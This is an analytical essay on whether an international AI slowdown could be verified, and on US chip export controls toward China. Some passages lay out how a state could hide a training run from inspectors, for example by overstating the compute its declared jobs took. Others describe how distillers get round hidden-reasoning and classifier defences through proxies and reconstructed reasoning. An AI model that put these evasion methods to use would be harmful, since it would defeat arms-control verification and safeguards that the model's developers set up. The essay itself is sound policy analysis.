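Intelligence agencies can monitor another country without its consent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from these agencies. But their evidence is harder to use, because an agency may refuse to reveal how it knows something, and other countries may then not believe it.

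### How a diversion might come to light

Suppose a country declares a data centre with 100,000 chips that serve customers, then uses 10,000 of them to train a stronger model in breach of the agreement.

The registry, the sales records and the satellites show nothing unusual because no chip has moved, and inspectors find every serial number in its place. A power meter for the whole site is only slightly more useful. If training makes each of the 10,000 chips draw 20% more power, the site's consumption rises by 2%, and a busy afternoon could cause the same increase.

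A sensor on every chip might raise the alarm within seconds, if Kimpson's results held at this scale and nobody had tampered with the reference recordings. Limits on communication would slow the training unless engineers installed faster links. Cameras could catch them doing so the same day, but only if someone was watching the right footage.

The country also has to account for what the 10,000 chips were doing. If it invents a tenth of its customer work, a monthly check of 30 random jobs has the same 96% chance of including an invented one. It could avoid this risk by submitting only genuine jobs and overstating how much computing they took. The other 90,000 chips would do all the declared work, and the country would claim that the work had needed 100,000. Every job would then pass when re-run. The verifier would notice only if it knew that the software should be about 11% more efficient,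 and Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the unsolved problems. The best hope of catching this kind of cheating may be an engineer who reports it, which could take weeks or years, or never happen.

Monthly checks would be fast enough even two years into a pause, when the response window in Gan's main example is under six months. Resolving a dispute over the results may take longer. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an ambiguous finding with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks. If each step took two months, the process would last six months, and a country that cheated two years into the pause could reach the frontier before it ended.

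### Four hard cases

Millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. Countries could search the sales records of the few companies that made the chips and ask owners to register them, but some would stay missing. Owners can also rent chips to users abroad, so every country with a large stock of chips would have to join the slowdown or accept checks. The missing chips would matter less each year as newer ones outperformed them, unless better algorithms made the old ones useful again.

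**Smaller and distributed training.** Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each may be able to train a model together over ordinary long-distance links, though less efficiently than one site with 100,000. If so, an agreement can't safely exempt small sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor data centres with only hundreds or low thousands of chips, which would mean many more inspections and many more hosts unwilling to accept them. Tracing chips from the factory still works when a country spreads them out. Whistleblowing does too, since more sites need more staff, who could report violations.

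Researchers keep finding algorithms that achieve the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given model halves every year, a run that takes 50,000 chips today will take 6,250 in three years. Inspectors would have to detect smaller and smaller breaches, which would eventually be too small to distinguish from measurement error. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification can't prevent a fixed level of capability forever. It can delay that capability while countries prepare defences, and limits on chip production or on experiments with new algorithms could extend the delay.

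**Telling research from ordinary use.** Most trials so far have tried to detect whether a chip is training a model. Automated AI research also relies heavily on AI agents, and in power readings an agent designing the next model probably looks much like one helping a customer with a website. Limits on communication between chips don't stop this research either. A person or program would have to examine what the agents are working on, which is what a country would least like to show. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check limits on AI research, and warns that such verification work may also serve as a guide for evaders.

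A rule based on large training runs is much easier to verify than one based on the purpose of the work, but it does not cover a growing share of what worries supporters of a slowdown.

### Why arms control is rare

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman studied this conflict between checking and secrecy in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing to arm less, but they seldom do, and Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. A state has to see enough of its rival's weapons to be sure of compliance, but what it sees may also help it win a war. Even when both sides would benefit from an agreement, they can reach one only if some level of inspection is enough to reassure one side and still safe for the other.

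They find this pattern in the rivalry between the great powers before the Second World War, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors helped to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme in 1995, partly by discovering that the country had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Comparing chip sales with declarations uses the same method. But American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's leadership, which is the kind of spying that inspected countries fear.

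These are case studies, and states have other reasons to avoid arms control, such as hoping to win the race. The argument also doesn't establish how much exposure is too much, and rivals have sometimes accepted a lot, as they did in two nuclear treaties.

### What missile inspectors could see

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 in three years, while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country could also station up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, had made a banned missile and still made a permitted one that looked similar, so the Americans could measure and X-ray what left the plant.

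The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited long-range weapons, and its inspectors counted the warheads on selected missiles. The host country could cover the warheads first, so the inspectors could check their number, which the treaty limited, while learning very little about their design.

The two treaties show that close rivals can accept intrusive inspection, but they still fit Coe and Vaynman's argument fairly well. Missiles are large and easy to count, and counting them reveals little about how to build one. The inspectors at Votkinsk also couldn't have stolen a missile, whereas a model's weights fit on a few portable drives. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were also improving quickly, so the treaties may be a weaker guide to what the United States and China would accept today.

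The INF inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials believed the tests had begun by about 2008. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The old inspections might have missed the missile anyway, because they covered former missile sites and one factory. Still, the dispute lasted far longer than any response window in Gan's model.

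### A treaty without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of violating it could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but understood the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

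A ban without verification thus failed to stop a determined cheat for about two decades. The case also weakens the hope that a large staff can't keep a secret. A whistleblower eventually came forward, but such a delay would be too long for an AI agreement with a response window of months.

The convention doesn't prove that inspections would have worked, because a small laboratory can make either vaccines or weapons. Countries later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. It argued that the system wouldn't catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk, which is nearly the same dilemma that Coe and Vaynman describe.

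AI resembles biology more than missiles in this respect. In 2023 Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, argued that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy. Inspectors then have to look closely to tell the uses apart, and they see a great deal when they do because the technology is so widespread.

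### Checks that reveal only the answer

The covers on START's warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their design, and several proposals try to protect secrets in a similar way when checking AI. In one of them, the two countries build a small data centre that both guard. The verifying country supplies the computers and makes sure nobody tampers with them. The inspected country controls the building, searches everyone who leaves and blocks all other communication. The inspected country then loads its training records, and the computers re-run samples and apply the agreed tests. Only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the data centre.

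Even a test designed to steal information could leak at most a thousand bits through a thousand pass-or-fail answers. That is about as much as a sentence of text, while the weights of a frontier model take up hundreds of billions of bytes or more.

Some chips can already do a version of this internally. A feature called Confidential Computing keeps data encrypted except while an approved program is using it, and then signs the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on private computing. It could be secure enough between parties that broadly trust each other, but probably not against a hostile government. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions and related security technology in 2024 alone.

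These methods help least when the result is "fail". The accused country will say that the test went wrong, and its rival will want to see the evidence before it restarts a race. Baker and colleagues suggest letting human inspectors, or AI systems whose memory the two sides can wipe afterwards, examine suspicious results more closely. But human inspectors would remember what they saw, and both sides would have to trust the AI systems before using them.

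A protected test also cannot find chips that nobody has submitted for testing. A country still has to reveal where its data centres are and roughly how much computing they can do, which gives a rival some information about the country's strength.

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected the more secure hardware to take at least two years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, tools including meters on chips, cryptographic proof that training followed the rules and privacy-preserving checks still didn't exist in a form governments could rely on. Funding has been small for a problem of this size. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in 2024 for one of the leading approaches, secure devices that monitor or restrict AI chips. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed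 up this work before anyone needs the tools. Until the tools are ready, an agreement would have to depend mostly on registries, inspectors, cameras and informants, and countries would have to accept more exposure or less certainty than they would like.

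## Chip export controls and the price of breaking away

AI chips are easier to count than algorithms or data, and one country can use export controls to withhold them from another without a treaty or inspectors abroad. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them since October 2022.

Chip export controls can support a slowdown in three ways. They can lengthen the American lead, which American companies can then use to develop AI more cautiously. They can slow China if it breaks away from the slowdown, which gives the United States more time to respond. The US government can also offer to relax them in return for Chinese restraint.

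These uses compete with each other. A company that spends five months of a seven-month lead on safety work has two months left to respond to a breakout. The government can bargain with an export control only if it is willing to give the control up, and once it does, the control no longer slows anyone down.

Controls also don't restrain the leader, and they may speed it up, because chips that don't go to China go to someone else, usually an American customer. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit whose podcast presenter favours slowing AI down, points out that Amazon doesn't expect to meet its customers' demand for computing this year or next.

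### Where the controls apply

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC relies on machines that print tiny patterns onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced kind. The chips also need very fast memory, known as high-bandwidth memory. Data centre operators then install the chips and may rent time on them to customers anywhere in the world.

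The US and Dutch governments have blocked sales of ASML's best chipmaking machines to China since 2019. China can still make decent chips with older machines, but it struggles to get enough memory for them. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted memory exports to China too, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of this year's AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

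The United States can restrict products made entirely abroad because it claims authority over goods that depend on American technology. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the 2024 rule extended this claim to foreign chipmaking machines containing any American chip, and that exporters must presume all of them do. Some of these machines need a licence for any destination in China. For most others, the rule applies only to sales to listed factories that make or will soon make advanced chips.

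### The rules in force in December 2026

BIS bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Rubin chips to China. The restriction depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary also needs a licence, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May.

Licensing rules are looser for the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell. BIS used to presume that it would refuse a licence, but in January its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions. Exports can't exceed half the quantity sold to American customers or reduce their supply, an American laboratory must test the chips, and the US government collects a 25% tariff when they pass through the country. The applicant must also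 list any remote users from China and several other countries, according to the Federal Register text (2026).

In practice the trade has stopped. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping them and didn't explain why. Beijing had also been holding the trade back, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China.

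The biggest change came on 19 November, when BIS extended its controls to rented computing. Since October 2023 exporters had needed a licence to export any advanced chip "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it was unclear whether this covered a Malaysian data centre that rented its chips to a Chinese company. Many companies assumed that it didn't. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now maintains that the rule had covered such rentals all along.

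Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. Data centres that already rent more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

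Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain American companies and, in the Emirates, for preapproved ones. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had never enforced. The repeal also removed a control on exporting model weights.

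The rental rule could face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export controls, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had this authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that the rule appears to expand the agency's powers.

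### The bills attached to the defence package

Congress may soon put some of these controls into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, so the bills have a good chance of becoming law.

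| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips overseas |
| Chip Security Act | Direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking machines and press allies to adopt equivalent ones |

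The MATCH Act deals with a gap in the export controls on chipmaking machines. American toolmakers can't service advanced machines in China's leading chip plants, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the April version of the bill, which would have banned sales to China of an older but still capable type of ASML machine. That version gave allies 150 days to adopt matching controls before the United States imposed its own on their companies. Lawmakers have since softened the part on servicing, so foreign toolmakers would need American permission instead of facing an outright ban.

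If the MATCH Act passes, no president could relax the controls it covers without Congress. This would protect the controls from lobbying and from presidents changing their minds, but it would also prevent a president from offering to relax them in any negotiation with China over a slowdown.

The present administration hasn't used chip controls as a concession in that way. In September the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the US had taken all national security controls "off the table" in trade talks, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). In November President Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. He didn't tie the offer to any limit on Chinese AI. A two-year-old chip may also be a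 weak incentive for a government that is holding 600,000 older ones at its border.

### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI compares the dates when American and Chinese companies release models of similar ability. By this method, Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk, and most other estimates are close to that. Release dates probably understate the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk guesses that this adds two months.

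The Institute for Progress estimated that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimated, partly from DeepSeek's published experiments, that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

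A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth 3.25 months. Distillation would then be worth two doublings, or four times as many chips, which is the comparison 80,000 Hours makes.

Subtracting 6.5 from 13 gives a lead of 6.5 months, close to Epoch's estimate of seven. The match is encouraging, but evidence on distillation is scarce and other estimates vary quite a lot. The match also no longer holds after ChinaTalk's adjustments, which add two months for unreleased models and at least 6.5 for everything China gains by following. Chinese companies would then be more than 15 months behind on their own, further than the compute gap predicts.

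Chinese companies might also be narrowing the gap by using their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek in particular has found impressive ways to get more from limited compute. ChinaTalk doubts that this explains much, because companies with more compute can run more experiments, and because Chinese methods spread to American companies as well. The source of Chinese progress matters a lot for a slowdown because, if American companies stopped, Chinese companies would soon run out of advances to copy but would continue to make progress through their own ingenuity.

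### What Chinese companies would do if American ones slowed

ChinaTalk's December analysis uses the word "drafting" instead of "distillation", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. A company that trails by a few months can use methods that the leader has already shown to work. It can also buy the same training data and practice environments later, perhaps for a tenth of the original price. It also learns from stolen secrets, blog posts and conversations at parties.

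ChinaTalk considers two ways American companies might slow down. One is to limit the inputs to development, for example by capping compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. Its Chinese rivals are also short of chips.

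A rough calculation from the Institute for Progress's figures suggests that ChinaTalk's conclusion is reasonable for a moderate cap but wouldn't hold for every proposal under discussion. If American companies cut the compute they use for capability research by three quarters and Chinese companies changed nothing, an advantage of 16 to 1 would shrink to 4 to 1. The lead that compute alone supports would eventually fall from 13 months to 6.5, before accounting for any distillation. Under the AI Futures Project's 5% cap, a company that now spends 64% of its compute on capability research would have to cut it by a factor of about 13, and the same lead would fall to about a month.

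American companies could also keep building but hold each new model back for longer. With fewer new models to learn from, Chinese companies would probably stay as far behind as before, and ChinaTalk says the gap might even widen. It suggests combining delays with limits on inputs, so that the delays make up for some of the lead lost to the limits.

American companies would lose revenue in either case, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

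The analysis has weak points, some of which ChinaTalk acknowledges. Nobody knows what form a slowdown would take, and the benefit of drafting depends on when one measures it. Delaying a model's release works only against copying that requires access to the model. Spies could still steal an unreleased model's weights, and departing employees could still take ideas with them. The whole argument also rests on the assumption that China will remain short of compute, which depends partly on the controls.

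### How much time controls could buy

Gan's earlier catch-up formula gives a rough idea of how much a control might lengthen the response window. The numbers below are illustrative, not forecasts. They start from Gan's main case, in which a follower six months behind keeps pace with the leader and needs 12 months to catch up once the leader stops. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so halving the speed requires removing three quarters of the compute.

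| Change | Follower's own research speed | Diffusion rate | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.0 |
| Remove half of its research compute | 71% | 100% | 14.1 |
| Remove three quarters of its research compute | 50% | 100% | 16.4 |
| Halve diffusion | 100% | 50% | 16.3 |
| Remove three quarters of its research compute and halve diffusion | 50% | 50% | 24.0 |

Removing three quarters of the follower's research compute thus gains about as much time as halving what it learns from the leader. It is also harder than it looks, because a government that is short of chips can move them from customers to researchers. Cutting a country's total compute by three quarters might therefore reduce its research compute by much less. A government preparing a breakout would be especially likely to move chips this way.

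Under the same formula, if the leader permanently halves its speed, the capability gap shrinks until the follower again matches its pace. If the leader then stops completely, the follower needs only 6.8 months to catch up instead of 12, just below the 6.89 months at which cooperation breaks down in Gan's main example. But if controls also halve the follower's own research speed, the catch-up time returns to 12 months. On these assumptions, an effective control could let the leader halve its speed without losing any time to respond.

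The formula probably overstates the benefit of every option, because it treats the follower's own research speed as constant. In Gan's fuller model, where that research accelerates, halving diffusion gains 2.9 months instead of 4.3. If Chinese companies do more of their own research than the example assumes, controls on compute become more valuable and defences against copying become less valuable.

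### How chips get through

By the end of 2027, about two thirds of China's AI compute will come from American chips, according to 80,000 Hours. Companies obtain some of them legally. This year they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards and used them for AI. The cards are meant for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits.

Smuggling is harder to measure, because finding one network doesn't reveal how many others there are. In one case, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on AI chips with those of an invented brand. Their network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth, or roughly 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. That is enough for a sizable cluster but far fewer than the 600,000 in Hong Kong.

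Models may contain evidence of the chips that trained them. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting their developers used Blackwell chips. This supports earlier claims by American officials about DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But the patterns can't show where the chips were, and a Chinese company could have rented them abroad at a time when many lawyers thought this was legal.

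Renting is the largest source of American compute for Chinese companies. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle for top chips, and ByteDance runs a cluster of them in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

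Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rental rule "sets everyone back in China". He has an interest in getting the rule changed, but his reaction suggests that it affects something his company needs.

### Who enforces the rental rule

The companies that sell and host the chips have to do much of the checking. An exporter has to find out whether a data centre screens its customers and whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a forbidden use. The rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company, which would be hard for a chip seller to discover.

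A Chinese company could try to stay below the limit by renting, say, 700 chips in each of 20 data centres. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that work as a single pool, so the company couldn't lawfully combine the chips for one large training run. It could apparently still use them for separate smaller experiments, which make up much of AI research.

Divisions within the administration could weaken enforcement. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS will still have to decide on the licences and pursue violations in data centres worldwide.

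Cooperation from the host country seems to help a lot. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring permits to re-export chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes. Malaysia's trade minister has since said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA.

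### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would make exported chips easier to trace. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Then in early December, the week of its chief executive's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the chips' locations for US government audits.

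A location check can show that a chip meant for Singapore is now in Shenzhen, but not who is using a chip that stayed in Singapore. A smuggler can also keep a chip offline or try to disable the location software. Tracking won't recover chips that left before tracking began.

A slowdown agreement could use the same data to check each country's register of its chips. The check would work only for chips whose makers take part, and a growing share of the chips in China comes from Huawei and its domestic competitors.

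The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market this year, while foreign suppliers fall to 21% from 34% last year. This forecast is compatible with the estimate that American chips will provide two thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, because TrendForce counts only one year's sales within China. The other estimate also includes chips bought in earlier years and, above all, those that Chinese companies rent abroad. American chips are also usually more powerful, so they make up a larger share of the computing than of the market.

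### Defending models against distillation

A model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, is often the most valuable material for distillation. Anthropic reported that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, in a campaign focused on software engineering and long tasks.

According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in fewer than 1%.

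Both figures come from the companies defending themselves. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures. Grey-market sellers in China resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their users' conversations as training data. Researchers have also shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Training other models on these reconstructions greatly improved them.

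Hiding a model's reasoning protects its programming skills least. A developer who uses Claude to write software can see every file it edits and every test it runs. A company copying Claude can keep the attempts that pass the tests and train its own model on them. Anthropic disclosed in February that about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges it had traced to Chinese companies came from MiniMax, whose campaign focused on AI agents that write code.

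Programming is also the ability a model needs most for automated AI research. The defences are therefore weakest for the abilities that a government planning a breakout would most want to copy. Companies could go further and sharply restrict who may use their models, but they would lose many paying customers.

### Whether the controls have worked

People who think the controls have failed usually cite DeepSeek first. In January 2025, more than two years after the main restrictions began, the company released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for only $6 million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was among those who concluded that the controls had failed. Chinese companies have since stayed only about half a year behind American ones, apparently with the help of Blackwell chips they weren't allowed to buy. Domestic suppliers have also taken over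 most of China's server market, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says China has made "real progress" on building its own supply chain.

Huang's opinion deserves some caution because he had a large market to regain, but the evidence about DeepSeek and rented chips doesn't depend on him.

Those who think the controls have worked point to China's shortage of compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of export controls. Huawei can't get enough memory, and the permit requirement in Malaysia had a quick effect. In their view, China has kept up because for years the controls did not cover rented compute, and because American companies let others copy their models.

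The second case is stronger on compute. A small gap between Chinese and American models doesn't prove that the controls failed, since the gap might have been even smaller without them, and the Institute for Progress's estimate could plausibly explain why it isn't larger. But some of the American advantage comes from money, though supporters tend to credit the controls with all of it. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than American companies even without the controls.

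Chinese policy also causes part of the shortage. The H200s in Hong Kong have already left the United States and apparently need only Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If Beijing decided to break away from the slowdown, it could let them in on the first day. Six hundred thousand H200s would fill six data centres of 100,000 chips each.

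## Whether trade restrictions bring rivals into an agreement

Chinese AI companies are short of compute, yet Beijing has left about 600,000 American chips waiting in Hong Kong. Chinese leaders seem to worry both about this year's supply and about depending on a supplier that can cut them off.

Export controls could make a joint slowdown easier to enforce because they make a breakout more difficult. But they may also convince the Chinese government that the slowdown is meant to hold China down, which could make an agreement harder to reach.

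### How Beijing responded to Amodei's plan

The state-run newspaper Global Times replied the day after Amodei published his first essay. Its commentary, which appears in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), accepted that AI could get out of control and called this a problem for all of humanity. But it described the plan as a Cold War script in which the United States first chokes China to widen the gap, then offers to negotiate a joint slowdown. It objected to the chip controls and to the measures against distillation and theft of model weights.

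This summary is hostile, but the sequence has a basis in Amodei's position. He wants the controls to stay in place during the talks, and The Brussels Times quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible".

The foreign ministry was more guarded. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reported that he said the next day that no country or company could develop effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. He did not accept a slowdown or rule one out in either answer.

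Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He also wants China to speed up building a system for managing AI security risks. So Chinese officials acknowledge the danger, at least in public, and object mainly to Americans setting the terms.

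Some Chinese researchers share the suspicion. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek. Liu wrote that he had no choice but to join the arms race, because other companies would build the models anyway if he slacked off, and that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI available to everyone. Most of the comments Zhang found supported him, though blog comments are weak evidence of what a whole profession thinks. If the attitude is common, it is also a problem for verification, because an engineer who considers the agreement an American plot is unlikely to report a breach.

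### Why a follower might refuse a freeze

The Brussels Times argues that China has good reasons to refuse an agreement. Chinese models appear to be closing the gap with American ones, and China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. A slowdown now would limit China's progress just as these advantages begin to matter.

The strength of this objection depends on which rule the countries adopt. If both agree to advance at half speed, China stays behind, and would still be behind if the agreement collapsed. The United States would find a fixed ceiling much harder to accept, because it would let China catch up.

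Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the United States and China each want to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over them. She asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to compute (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

American diplomats faced this problem in 2024, when they held talks with China on AI risk in Switzerland. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap.

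Later that year, though, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The chip controls were still in force, so controls evidently don't prevent every agreement. But China had to give up very little for this one and would have to give up a great deal for a slowdown.

### Self-sufficiency and rare earths

Controls also give China a reason to replace American technology. The government had already made this a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, but Chinese AI companies mostly preferred Nvidia's chips. The controls gave domestic chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought abroad. In May 2024 the state also set up a third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

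The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, and that this industry was probably many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right on both points, the controls are still effective but will gradually become less so. That may be acceptable if the next two or three years are the dangerous ones, but it would be a bigger problem if the slowdown had to last a decade.

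Offering chips can also encourage self-sufficiency. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese officials found the remark insulting and discouraged companies from buying the chips.

China can retaliate with its own export restrictions. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers use in magnets for cars, missiles and industrial machines. In December 2024, the day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Ford stopped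 production at a Chicago factory for a week because it ran short of magnets.

In October 2025 China announced much broader rules that would have covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, an approach similar to the one the United States takes with chips. Three weeks later the two governments agreed on a truce. China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of companies already on it.

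In September 2026 they extended the truce by only two months, according to The Brussels Times. InfoCom, a Greek trade publication, reported that the White House said they were still working on American complaints about rare earth shortages.

Chinese officials could reasonably conclude from this that retaliating gets restrictions eased. In July 2025, Washington again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip weaker than the H200. Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal on magnets, and it was unrelated to Chinese restraint in AI.

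### The argument that scarcity brings a rival to negotiate

Supporters of controls can answer that China has no reason to accept a slowdown while it thinks it can win. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. A larger gap might change China's mind.

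Amodei set out a version of this strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Democracies would use controls on chips and equipment to build a decisive lead, and would offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. Adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than by continuing to compete.

In terms of the payoff table from Gan's model, the argument for export controls is that they lower R, the follower's payoff from a race, which makes restraint look better by comparison. But permanent controls also lower C, the payoff from restraint, so a country that would be as short of chips under an agreement as in a race gains no reason to sign.

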